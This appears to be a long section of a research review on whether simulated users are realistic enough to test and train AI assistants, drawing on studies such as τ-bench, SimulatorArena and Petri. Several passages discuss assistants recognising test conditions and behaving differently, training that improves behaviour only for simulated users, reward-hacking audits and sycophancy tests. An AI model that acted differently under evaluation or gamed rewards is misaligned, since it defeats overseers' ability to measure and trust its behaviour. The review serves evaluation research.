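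Even a company's own corpus goes out of date. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. They forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour from people's conversations with GPT-5.2, and estimate that this mismatch alone would have put no forecast off by more than a factor of about 2.5. An error of that size is acceptable for telling whether a problem is common or very rare, but not for choosing between two similar assistants.

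It is harder to establish that the result holds for a new assistant, because the discriminator checks the simulator only on conversations with existing ones. Two simulators could behave identically in all of those conversations and differ completely when a new assistant does something unusual. One can still argue that the result would carry over, because the users will be the same people, and a simulator trained on logs that contain good answers, bad answers, refusals and misunderstandings may have learned how people respond in general.

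*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which replays recorded programming sessions with new coding agents, has an explicit version of this problem. Its simulated user reacts only to things for which the recording contains relevant evidence. If a new agent fills the code with comments and the real user never reacted to comments, the simulated user ignores them. It also makes no new requests, even if the agent's work would have prompted the real user to make some.

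A simulator that passes the test on five-turn conversations may still fail on longer ones. The best argument that it won't is that a simulator with no detectable fault in five turns has probably learned how people talk, and nothing in particular changes at the sixth. But a small fault can stay within the tolerance at first and exceed it later. If a cue appears in 52% of simulated turns and 48% of human ones, independently each time, the best possible accuracy is 54% with five turns and 59% with 31. Some faults also can't occur early, such as failing to lose patience after an hour.

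*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, from the Anthropic Fellows Program, reports a case where a simulated user's initial realism didn't last. The researchers worked with Petri, an open-source program in which one language model, the auditor, plays the user to test another for misbehaviour. They gave the auditor a tool that turned a short description into a realistic user message. A language-model judge compared the auditor's messages with real ones from WildChat. The judge picked the auditor's opening message as the real one 47% of the time when the auditor had the tool, up from 23% without it.

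The tool made no improvement on entire audits of up to 30 turns. The judge's reasoning cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of cases, down from 21%, but still mentioned the harmful scenario and the conversation's neat narrative arc. A test of opening messages would have missed the arc, which only a whole conversation has.

### Three constructed simulators

The assumptions are easier to examine with simulators whose faults we choose ourselves.

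The first simulator takes a logged conversation and sends its user messages in the original order, whatever the assistant replies. Every message comes from a real person, so a discriminator that sees only the user's side can't beat chance, however much data it trains on. A discriminator that sees the whole dialogue can detect when an old message doesn't fit a new reply, and so can a person or a language model that hasn't been trained for the task. They succeed less often when the new assistant's replies are close to the logged ones, because the replayed messages then mostly fit.

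The stricter design described earlier, in which the person and the simulator continue the same logged conversation, is the worst choice here because the replaying simulator would send the person's exact message. It would pass perfectly without being able to respond to anything.

Replaying is still sound up to the first new reply, because until then the person's messages were responses to that conversation. Williams and colleagues stop at that reply. They acknowledge that their method may miss how users and the model adapt to each other over several turns, though simulating more turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts in early experiments.

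The second simulator writes exactly as people do, typing errors included, but accepts every answer. Suppose real users object in 14% of the messages they send after a reply, about the rate in one model-labelled set of WildChat conversations. A discriminator can then learn that any objection proves the user is human. This rule is at most 57% accurate on one message, but 76% on five, if the objections are independent. A person who reads one conversation at a time has little evidence to judge by, since most real users don't object to a given answer either.

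This simulator would be much harder to detect if it objected in 14% of its messages, chosen at random, because the user's side of the conversation may then look normal. The discriminator would have to work out which answers deserved an objection, which could mean running the assistant's code or checking its facts. An assistant tested with either version of the simulator would get little or no credit for correct answers.

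The third simulator behaves perfectly but starts every message with "Okay so", a fixed mark like the two trailing spaces in an earlier example. A trained discriminator will identify it almost every time, while a person with no labelled examples would probably not find the phrase suspicious. The 19-feature random forest from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* has no feature for the phrase, so it would detect at most a tiny difference in length.

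| Simulator | Trained discriminator, one user message | Trained discriminator, five user messages without replies | Trained discriminator, whole dialogue | Person or untrained model, whole dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replays logged messages | Chance | Chance | Above chance if old messages don't fit new replies | Above chance if the misfit is obvious |
| Accepts every answer | Up to 57% | Up to 76% | Up to 76% with five messages | Probably near chance |
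| Leaves a fixed mark | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Probably near chance |

A discriminator that reads only user messages ranks simulators in almost the reverse of the order a tester needs. It places the replaying simulator, which can't react, first and the one that behaves perfectly last.

### Good and bad shopping assistants

ConvApparel directly tests whether simulated users react realistically to an unfamiliar assistant. This test, called counterfactual validation, uses the study's two recommenders. The researchers prompted the bad one to be unhelpful and confusing, for example by subtly misinterpreting keywords and talking about irrelevant trivia. They also made its product search worse by giving the search only partial information about each item.

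The people in the study reacted as expected. Their average reported frustration rose from 0.06 with the good recommender to 0.16 with the bad one, while satisfaction fell from 0.38 to 0.23. Their acceptance rate for recommendations dropped by 10.8%, though this drop wasn't statistically significant.

Meshi and colleagues then rebuilt the fine-tuned simulator and the simulator that pastes similar human conversations into its prompt, using only human conversations with the good recommender. When these simulators were paired with the bad recommender, they showed more frustration, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations. They reacted more like people than the purely prompted simulator did. For the reverse test, using conversations with the bad recommender to simulate users of the good one, there was too little data for fine-tuning, but the simulator with pasted examples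 again adapted similarly to people.

A discriminator had scored all three types of simulator at about 0.004 for human-likeness. (The versions it scored were built from conversations with both recommenders, but training on fewer conversations is unlikely to have made the simulators much harder to detect.) So a simulator can be almost perfectly detectable and still react to a worse assistant roughly as people do. The scores also didn't distinguish the two types that reacted more realistically from the third.

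The experiment does not show that these simulators would react realistically to new assistants in general. Meshi and colleagues tested only one kind of bad recommender, and they point out that an assistant could instead be repetitive, too wordy or too formal. Some people had also been frustrated with the good recommender, so frustration was not entirely new to the simulators. To react correctly, a simulator mainly had to show it more often.

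Measuring a simulated user's frustration is also difficult. A language model inferred it from the transcripts, but when Meshi and colleagues compared such inferences with real participants' own reports, the correlation was only 0.17. Human readers did no better, at 0.12. The model also exaggerated the difference between the two recommenders, so its ratings are more useful for judging the direction of a change than its size.

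Researchers can also write the unfamiliar reply themselves, which takes less work than building a second assistant. In their tests of UserLM-8B, Naous and colleagues had simulated users ask 2,000 open-ended questions, then gave them a reply that steered towards something they hadn't asked for. A robust simulator should stick to its original request. Because every conversation gets the same kind of reply, researchers can compare simulators in a situation that may be rare in logs.

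### Realistic wording and realistic dissatisfaction

Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, measured wording and dissatisfaction separately. They wanted simulators that evaluate the assistant as well as talk to it, so they used Gemini 3.1 Pro to infer what users in WildChat conversations thought of the assistant's last reply. Each inferred evaluation included a rating from 1 to 5 and whether the user's next message was a critique, praise or neither. Gemini labelled 14% of the messages as critiques and 1% as praise. They then trained some simulators to write such an evaluation before each message, and others to write only the message.

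For the test, each simulator continued real conversations at 9,484 points. The researchers used Gemini to classify each simulated message as a critique or not, and compared the result with the label for the real user's message. To measure wording, they compared ten statistics of the simulated text, including message length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary, with those of human text. An alignment of 1 means a perfect match.

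| Simulator | Real critiques that the simulator also made | Simulator's critiques that matched a real one | F1 score for critiques | Alignment of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 65.2% | 100.0% | 79.0 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B, prompted | 50.5% | 100.0% | 67.1 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned | 61.8% | 93.4% | 74.4 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned with evaluations | 60.3% | 92.6% | 73.0 | 0.86 |
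| Gemma 3 27B, prompted | 59.6% | 92.1% | 72.4 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned | 61.1% | 93.0% | 73.8 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned with evaluations | 56.0% | 92.9% | 69.9 | 0.85 |

Fine-tuning the largest Gemma model brought its wording much closer to people's but hardly changed its critiques. Prompted Gemini had the best F1 score for critiques despite fairly unrealistic wording. For the smaller Gemma model, both improved together, so wording and critiques are related, but one is a poor guide to the other.

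The researchers also varied what the 12-billion-parameter simulator wrote in its evaluation. When it wrote only a rating, it had the best F1 score (76.4) and the least realistic wording (0.80) of the versions they compared. When it wrote all five parts, including the user's thoughts, its wording was the most realistic, but its F1 score fell to 73.0. They suggest that writing out thoughts makes a simulator more cautious about criticising.

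Gemini's lead in critiques may be exaggerated, because Gemini also supplied the labels and judged the results. The 100% figures are also surprising, since real users don't all complain about the same replies. The researchers also chose half of the test conversations because they contained a critique, which raised the share of critiques to 37% of messages. At the usual 14%, the fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter model's figure would be about 79% instead of 93.0%.

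Even a perfect simulator would miss some critiques in this test, because two people who receive the same disappointing reply may respond differently, and the log records only one response. Comparing how often simulated and real users object in the same kind of situation is therefore more informative.

### Objecting as often as people, but at the wrong times

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares real and simulated users' replies in about 1,800 WildChat conversations where the user had stated a position and the assistant had either challenged or endorsed it. Simulators wrote the user's next message from the same point in the conversation, and a language model judged whether each real or simulated message pushed back. The table covers only users who replied, and the Claude simulators ran on only 200 of the conversations.

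| Source of the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Real users pushed back more when the assistant disagreed with them than when it agreed. GPT-6 Luna pushed back equally often in both cases, but its rate depended on whether the assistant's position was correct. When the assistant agreed with the user, Luna pushed back 16.2% of the time if another model judged the position correct and 58.1% if it judged it incorrect, compared with 7.2% and 12.2% for real users. Luna therefore often argued against a mistaken claim that it was supposed to hold.

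This matters for tests of sycophancy, which measure whether an assistant gives in to a user who is wrong. As Huang points out, a simulator like Luna puts pressure on the assistant mainly when the assistant is wrong. An assistant could then do well by accepting valid corrections, without having to resist invalid ones.

Huang tried to correct Luna by adding to its prompt three real messages from similar conversations with the same kind of assistant reply. Luna's pushback rate fell to about 24%, closer to the human level, but was still almost the same after challenges as after endorsements. In another experiment, Huang instructed Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. This restored a realistic difference between the two situations, though Luna still disputed challenges it judged wrong.

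A discriminator could easily miss this kind of fault. A simulator might push back 14.35% of the time after both challenges and endorsements, the average of the two human rates. After a challenge, its simulated users would then push back about 30% less often than real ones. If the conversations are evenly divided and nothing else differs, a discriminator that reads only the user's messages cannot detect the difference, and one that also reads the assistant's reply can reach 53% accuracy at best. As calculated earlier, researchers would need about 1,700 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy of 53%.

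The size of Luna's fault is uncertain, because it often answered a challenge with something like "I meant ...", which Huang's main analysis doesn't count as pushback. If between 30% and 50% of these messages were really pushback, the gap between Luna and real users would shrink from 12 percentage points to between 5 and 8, and counting all of them would remove it. The finding about correct and incorrect positions holds under each of Huang's definitions, but language models decided what was correct. The simulators also differ greatly. Both larger Claude models distinguished challenges from endorsements at least as strongly as people did, but they objected far too often.

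### When the assistant notices the cue

A simulator can still be useful if a discriminator can identify it. Developers could use a simulator that behaves just like real users except for saying "Okay so", provided that the phrase doesn't affect how the assistant responds. But the assistant is also a language model that reads the user's messages, so it may be able to recognise the simulator by the same phrase. It might then behave differently with simulated users than with real ones.

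*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* is the source of the earlier warning that an assistant in training might improve only for simulated users. This could happen if the assistant's activations distinguish simulated users from real ones, because reinforcement learning could then change its behaviour only when that signal is present. To prevent this, the paper proposes training the simulator against a discriminator that reads the assistant's activations, or those of a similar model, instead of the text. Once this discriminator can't tell simulated users from real ones, reinforcement learning should no longer be able to change the assistant's behaviour for simulated users alone.

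The paper offers no experiment and does not explain why an assistant would learn to improve only for simulated users. If every training conversation is simulated, an assistant that improves for everyone earns the same reward, so the reward alone does not favour the narrower behaviour. The incentive to learn it would be stronger if training also included real conversations that rewarded something different, because the mark would then help the assistant tell which behaviour to use.

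The proposed remedy, a discriminator that reads the assistant's activations, may go out of date and need retraining because training the assistant changes those activations. It would also give the same incomplete guarantee as any other discriminator.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual. Anthropic describes this risk in a post about making Petri more realistic. Its researchers revised the scenarios so that models would mention less often that they were being tested. They expect this to reduce unspoken suspicion too, but say they have no concrete evidence yet of how much.

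Language models can recognise some simulated users when asked. In the Petri experiment above, without the new tool, the judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) correctly identified the real opening message in 77% of pairs. But such figures depend on how the researchers run the comparison. According to *Measuring eval awareness*, the same model was 30 to 43 percentage points more likely to accept a simulated transcript as real if it came second in the pair. For Claude Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. Averaging over both orders removes the bias from the overall rate, but the judge's individual decisions remain unreliable.

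A judge also has an easier task than an assistant. It compares two transcripts and is told that one is simulated, while an assistant in a test sees one conversation and gets no such hint. The judge's success therefore shows that the transcripts contain enough information to distinguish simulated users from real ones, but it doesn't show that the assistant uses that information.

Evidence from real conversations suggests that artificial material makes models more likely to suspect a test. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of this suspicion about as often in replayed ChatGPT conversations as in actual use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. OpenAI writes that models don't seem able to distinguish replayed conversations from real traffic. But traditional evaluations differ from everyday use in many ways, including how difficult or harmful the requests are,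 so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the suspicion came from the way simulated users write.

There is less evidence that recognition changes what the assistant does. In another project on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers gave the Petri auditor real deployment resources to use in tests for reward hacking. The share of comparisons in which a judge took the audit for the real conversation rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the tested models' rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly. This is only partly reassuring, because the judge still identified most of the audits, and a model that recognised the test both with and without those resources might have behaved the same way each time.

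A developer could test a particular cue more directly by adding it to real conversations. For the "Okay so" simulator, they could have the assistant reply to the last user message in each logged conversation, both as written and with "Okay so" in front, and compare the failure rates. After training on simulated users, they could repeat the comparison to see whether the assistant had improved as much without the cue as with it.

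## Whether realistic simulated users predict results with real users

A simulator's predictive validity is how closely an assistant's results with simulated users match its results with real ones. To measure it, researchers have people and simulators use the same assistant for the same tasks, then compare the outcomes. This costs much more than training a discriminator, but it directly tests whether developers can rely on the simulator.

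### Success rates, rankings and kinds of failure

Developers may want a simulator to predict an assistant's success rate, its rank among several assistants, or the kinds of failure that users will encounter. A simulator can be good at one of these and poor at the others. Suppose that four assistants complete the following shares of their tasks (the figures are invented):

| Assistant | Real users | Simulator A | Simulator B |
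|---|---|---|---|
| W | 50% | 68% | 58% |
| X | 55% | 72% | 52% |
| Y | 60% | 76% | 63% |
| Z | 65% | 80% | 57% |
| Average | 57.5% | 74% | 57.5% |

Simulator A inflates every score by 15 to 18 points but ranks the four assistants correctly. Simulator B gets the average exactly right, but its ranking has no correlation with the real one. A developer who wants to release the best assistant should therefore use A. If the developer instead releases every assistant with a success rate of at least 65%, only Z qualifies, but the developer would approve all four using A and none using B. Because A's error is nearly constant, one study with people would be enough to estimate it and correct later scores.

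The table doesn't show why the assistants fail. An assistant might fail 40% of both real and simulated users, but for different reasons. For example, real users might leave out their order numbers, while simulated users supply them and then receive the wrong refund. The success rates would match, but a developer relying on the simulation would fix the refund errors first instead of the problem real users have.

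### Success with people and with simulated customers

τ-bench is a benchmark for customer-service agents that work for a shop or an airline. A simulated customer asks for something like an exchange, and the agent can look up and change records in a database. The agent passes if the final database matches the expected one and its replies contain any information the task required.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares simulated customers with real people on 165 tasks. The researchers had 451 people play the customers, with three different people doing each task, and then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the customer, with a highest success rate of 77.8%, which overestimates its success with people by 14 percentage points.

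The researchers describe these simulators as an "easy mode" for the agent, because they volunteer information and stay cooperative when the agent makes mistakes. But the agent did worse with four models, including UserLM-8B, that others had trained to simulate users or write like people than it did with real people. The researchers attribute this to the models' weak ability to follow complex instructions, not to greater realism.

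A similar doubt applies to the people in the study, who were following a script about orders they had never placed. Some may have misread it. The researchers used a language model to filter out conversations with poor role-playing, but smaller mistakes could remain. In *Lost in Simulation*, which also used τ-bench, the researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the human failures and 40.0% of the simulated ones. Actual customers also make mistakes, but they know what they want. If participants' trouble with the scripts lowered the 63.6% figure, simulators overestimate success with actual customers by less than 14 points.

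The estimate also depends on which model plays the customer. *Lost in Simulation* kept GPT-4o as the agent and tried four models as the customer in 115 shopping tasks. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are averages of three runs, with standard deviations between 1.2 and 3.5 points, so the nine-point gap between the two Claude models is probably not just noise. The researchers can't tell whether Sonnet 4.5 is a more capable customer or was trained on the benchmark's tasks. Either way, developers who test each of two agents with a different simulator could mistake a gap of this size for a difference between the agents.

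### When errors cancel out in the average

The human part of *Lost in Simulation* used 18 shopping tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. A task's difficulty level was the agent's success rate, from 0% to 100%, over five runs with GPT-4o as the customer. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each did four tasks.

They measured the mismatch with an adapted version of expected calibration error, or ECE:

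ECE = Σ wᵢ |humanᵢ − simulatedᵢ|

Here humanᵢ and simulatedᵢ are the agent's success rates at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. Overestimates at one level can't cancel underestimates at another, as they can in an overall average.

American participants succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to the simulated customers' 50.0%, but the expected calibration error (ECE) was 15.1 points. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on the hardest tasks, where simulated customers never did, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where simulated customers had a 60% success rate.

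Part of this error probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task with a true success rate of 25% will fail in all five runs about 24% of the time. Some tasks at the 0% level would therefore probably have had some successes in a new set of runs with the same simulator. When the researchers reran the simulation with less polite customers, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to another level. They interpret this as sensitivity to the prompt, but chance alone would have moved some tasks. Using one set of runs to sort the tasks and another to compare the simulator with people would avoid the problem.

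The simulator also represented some groups of people better than others:

| Customer | Agent's success rate | ECE, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated (GPT-4o) | 50.0% | – |
| White Americans who speak Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Indians aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenyans aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
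| Nigerians aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated success rate is almost the same as the first American group's and about 11 points higher than the second's. The gap between the two groups remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. They recruited only White speakers of one dialect and only Black speakers of the other, so they can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was larger, at 19 points, though only 22 of them spoke African American Vernacular English. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

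Telling the simulator where its user lives didn't reliably help. The researchers gave it a typical name and a city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. ECE fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, hardly changed for Nigerians and rose by 8.6 points for Kenyans. With three tasks per level, some of these changes could be noise.

### Different failures and different feedback

The agent also failed in different ways with simulated customers. *Lost in Simulation* counted four kinds of error, and one conversation could contain several:

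| Share of conversations with the error | Simulated customers | Speakers of Standard American English | Speakers of African American Vernacular English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right action, wrong details | 32.2% | 25.2% | 39.0% |
| Missing action | 17.8% | 18.5% | 23.0% |
| Unnecessary action | 5.6% | 9.5% | 10.7% |
| Missing or wrong information in replies | 31.4% | 16.2% | 15.5% |

A developer who had only the simulated results would give about equal priority to fixing wrong or missing information and fixing wrong details. With people, wrong details were the bigger problem, especially for the second American group. The researchers also blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures they read with simulated customers, but only 24.5% of those with people. They read 45 conversations of each kind, so the true gap could be from about 5 to 44 percentage points. Simulation could therefore lead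 developers to work on how the agent carries out clear requests and neglect how it handles confused ones.

Some testers also ask the simulator for feedback on the assistant. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, participants completed a survey about the agent after each conversation, and language models answered the same questions. GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points more human-like than people did on a three-option scale, where the largest possible difference is 2. Its ratings for willingness to use the agent again were also 0.83 points higher on a five-option scale. But it was slightly less likely to rate the task as completed, so its feedback wasn't more positive on every question.

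People also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. The researchers conclude that the check misses much of what people care about. People can also misjudge success, since a customer in a chat can't inspect the database to confirm that the agent ordered the right lamp. A simulator might therefore predict the automatic result well and customer satisfaction badly, or the reverse. Researchers who report predictive validity should say which of the two they are predicting.

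### Ranking nine assistants

In both τ-bench studies, people used only one agent, so the studies can't show whether simulators rank agents correctly. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) had 107 people use nine assistants and collected 909 conversations, about half on maths tutoring and half on document writing. Participants chose their own maths problem or writing topic and afterwards rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

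Dou and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each user with eleven sets of instructions. The simplest contained only the task and relevant background. Others included a request to reason before each message, a limit keeping message length within the range the person had used, or a profile of the person. A profile could cover writing style (such as grammar mistakes), interaction style (such as how often the person asked for clarification), and what the person knew or wanted. GPT-4o also rated the assistant in each simulated conversation.

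To compare these ratings with people's, the researchers averaged them within each of 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. With the best instructions, the correlation was 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for writing, compared with 0.61 and 0.55 for a simulator that reasoned but had no profile.

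When the same rater read the real conversations instead, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing. For tutoring, replacing the person with the best simulator therefore reduced accuracy only slightly more than using the rater already had.

The simulators' rankings of the nine assistants matched people's rankings much more closely in tutoring than in writing. When each assistant's ratings are averaged, the rank correlations range from 0.85 to 0.97 for tutoring and from 0.17 to 0.47 for writing. The spread of people's average ratings helps explain the difference. In tutoring, the averages ranged from 5.61 to 8.41, but in writing, seven of the nine assistants averaged between 8.45 and 8.82. The simulators could identify the two weak writing assistants, but their ranking of the other seven had little relation to people's. With 51 human conversations per assistant,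 people's own ranking might also change if the study were repeated.

These correlations may overstate how well the method would work on a new assistant. GPT-4o extracted each profile from the conversation that the simulator was then supposed to reproduce. If a student stayed confused because the tutor explained badly, the profile could describe someone who struggles with the concept and keeps asking for help. The simulator would then have a hint about how the tutor performed. A fairer test would take the profile from a person's conversation with one assistant and use it to predict their rating of another.

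Predictions for single conversations were much weaker, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.38. Even when two real people worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, only one of them got the right answer in 35.3% of cases.

### Whether more realistic simulators predict better

Dou and colleagues measured realism separately, so we can check whether realism and prediction improve together. A language-model judge read one real and one simulated conversation and tried to pick the real one. The table shows how far the judge's accuracy was from the 50% expected from guessing, and the correlation with people's ratings across the 27 groups. A smaller distance from 50% means a more realistic simulator. Every simulator except the first reasoned before each message.

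| Simulator's instructions | Tutoring: judge's distance from chance | Tutoring: correlation with people | Writing: judge's distance from chance | Writing: correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 17.8 | 0.55 | 34.9 | 0.26 |
| Task with reasoning | 12.8 | 0.61 | 38.0 | 0.55 |
| Length limits | 12.1 | 0.66 | 10.6 | 0.71 |
| Interaction style | 14.5 | 0.77 | 24.3 | 0.61 |
| Writing style and length limits | 5.1 | 0.63 | 13.6 | 0.62 |
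| Full profile | 15.6 | 0.65 | 31.8 | 0.70 |

The published figures for all eleven simulators give a rank correlation between realism and accuracy at predicting real users' ratings of 0.25 for tutoring and 0.69 for writing. In tutoring, the simulator that was hardest to tell from real users ranked eighth at predicting their ratings. In writing, the simulator with a full profile was easy to identify as simulated but predicted ratings almost as well as any other.

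Using the judge's rating of similarity in interaction style instead of its accuracy reverses the order, giving about 0.56 for tutoring and 0.33 for writing. All four values are positive, so realism may help, but eleven variations on one model are too few to establish how much. With so few, 0.25 is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* covers more simulators. Its User-Sim Index, or USI, is the average of six scores out of 100:

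USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6

D1 to D4 measure similarity to people on the four groups of features described earlier, from communication style to error reaction. Each averages several features. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. ECE here is a proportion between 0 and 1, and Eval measures how closely the model's survey answers matched people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an index of 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7.

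Only one of the six scores concerns the agent's success rate, so a simulator can have a high index but predict success badly. The component scores are more informative than the index. In the published figures for the 31 simulators, the rank correlation between average behavioural similarity (D1 to D4) and accuracy in predicting success (low ECE) is only 0.13. GPT-5.1 ranked second for behavioural similarity but had an ECE of 17.2 percentage points, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked 29th and had the lowest ECE, 8.1 points.

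Behaviour may still matter for prediction. One group of people also had an average ECE of 8.1 points when predicting another group's success, so even a perfect simulator would probably score about that. Eleven of the 31 simulators came within three points of this, and much of the difference among those eleven could be noise. The behavioural measures count words and phrases, so they could miss the behaviour that affects the agent. Still, if average similarity on these measures strongly determined predictive accuracy, 31 simulators should have been enough to show it.

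A small experiment in the same study suggests that more realistic behaviour can make predictions worse. The researchers told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and object to errors. On 50 tasks, its share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%, and it put less of its information into its first two messages. But it expressed uncertainty more than people did, and its ECE rose from 18 to 29 points. The same model's ECE was 10.2 points on the full set of 165 tasks, so estimates from 50 tasks are unreliable.

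None of these comparisons uses a discriminator trained on the simulators' own conversations. The closest evidence comes from DIAL. Its simulators became harder to detect and better at predicting chatbots' real issue rates over adversarial training, but they were successive versions of one simulator. A stronger test would be to train a new discriminator for each of the 31 simulators and compare its accuracy with the simulator's ECE, with enough human conversations per task to reduce the noise.

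### GPT-4o's lower score with UserLM-8B

Naous and colleagues simulated users who wanted help with 65 maths and programming tasks, running each task ten times with GPT-4o as the assistant. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of the tasks when it also played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. They describe the lower figure as a more realistic estimate, and it may seem more credible if simulators usually make assistants look too good.

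No people did these tasks, so the experiment can't show which figure is closer to the truth. The results by subject suggest another explanation for at least part of the drop:

| | Maths: GPT-4o as user | Maths: UserLM-8B | Programming: GPT-4o as user | Programming: UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task information that the user revealed | 97.1% | 76.5% | 79.1% | 76.6% |
| Tasks solved | 85% | 46% | 70% | 63% |

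Every piece of information in the maths problems was needed to solve them. UserLM-8B revealed 76.5% of it on average, so at least 23.5% of its maths conversations must have left something out. The true share is probably much higher, because most users would omit one fact rather than all of them. An assistant can't reliably calculate a total price if the user never mentions one of the items. In programming, where the two simulators revealed about the same amount, the score fell by only seven points. Judging by the overall averages, about 30% of the tasks were maths problems, and these account for roughly 70% of the drop.

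The researchers' settings may also have contributed. They discarded any UserLM-8B message longer than 25 words, because longer ones tended to reveal the whole problem at once and they wanted to study conversations where details emerge gradually. They also prevented the simulator from ending the conversation, which should have given it more chances to supply missing facts. UserLM-8B added demands that were not part of the task in 43.8% of conversations, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o. Some of these, such as a ban on Python's built-in minimum function, would make a programming task harder.

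Real users leave things out too, so an assistant that fails to ask for a missing number has a real weakness. How much this matters depends on how often people would leave the number out and never supply it. In the UserLM-2.0 study, UserLM-8B left out far more of its sub-goals than real users did, although the comparison favoured the people because the sub-goals came from their own conversations. On τ-bench, the agent was also less successful with UserLM-8B than with people. GPT-4o's score with real users on the maths and programming tasks could therefore lie between 57.4% and 74.6%, or outside that range. The fall between those two scores is not enough to show that UserLM-8B is the better predictor.

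### Judging a simulator by its use

One view is that developers should judge a simulator only by how well it serves its purpose. If they need to rank assistants, they should check whether the simulator ranks them correctly and ignore whether it sounds human. Tester-based evaluation follows this approach. Researchers assemble pairs of assistants where they already know which is better, perhaps because one is a deliberately damaged copy of the other, and count how often the simulator ranks the better one higher. ConvApparel's good and bad shopping assistants, used for counterfactual validation, are one such pair.

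This approach doesn't penalise a simulator for harmless differences, such as a fixed opening phrase. It would also catch a believable simulator that accepts every answer, because it would rate good and bad assistants the same. But damaged copies are usually easy to recognise as worse, so a simulator that passes a test with them could still fail to rank the seven similar writing assistants in *SimulatorArena*.

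A simulator that ranked past agents correctly may also fail on later ones if they differ in new ways. Suppose simulated customers always give their order numbers, and a simulator has ranked ten agents correctly because they differed mainly in how well they used the database. A developer then teaches an eleventh agent to ask for missing order numbers. Its success rate with real customers rises from 64% to 72%, but its simulated score stays the same. The developer could have found the problem before collecting any real results by checking whether simulated customers leave out order numbers as often as real ones.

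Realism matters most when developers have no results from real users to compare with, such as when they are testing an assistant before release or looking for failures too rare or too harmful to study with volunteers. They then have to argue that the simulator behaves like people in the ways that affect the result. A general human-likeness score is weak support for that argument, because it can depend on cues that don't affect the assistant's responses.

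*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends that developers compare many agents in simulation, then have people complete a smaller set of tasks from every domain, some easy and some hard. Developers would then report whether the ranking and main conclusions hold with real users. A small sample can only confirm large differences between agents.

### Whether better simulators train better assistants

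Naous and colleagues expect better user simulators to help developers build better assistants, but they didn't train an assistant to test this. Two studies described earlier trained assistants and then tested them with people. Suh and colleagues found that the choice of simulator mattered. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* reported a gain, but in the simplest analysis it was small enough that it could be due to chance.

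The best simulator for training may not be the best for prediction. A simulator that leaves out facts more often than people do will underestimate an assistant's success rate. But if it supplies those facts when asked, training with it could teach the assistant to ask, which would also help real users who forget to include them. If it never supplies them, the assistant can't succeed by asking and might learn to guess instead. For training, how the simulator responds to a good question can matter more than whether it leaves out facts at the human rate.
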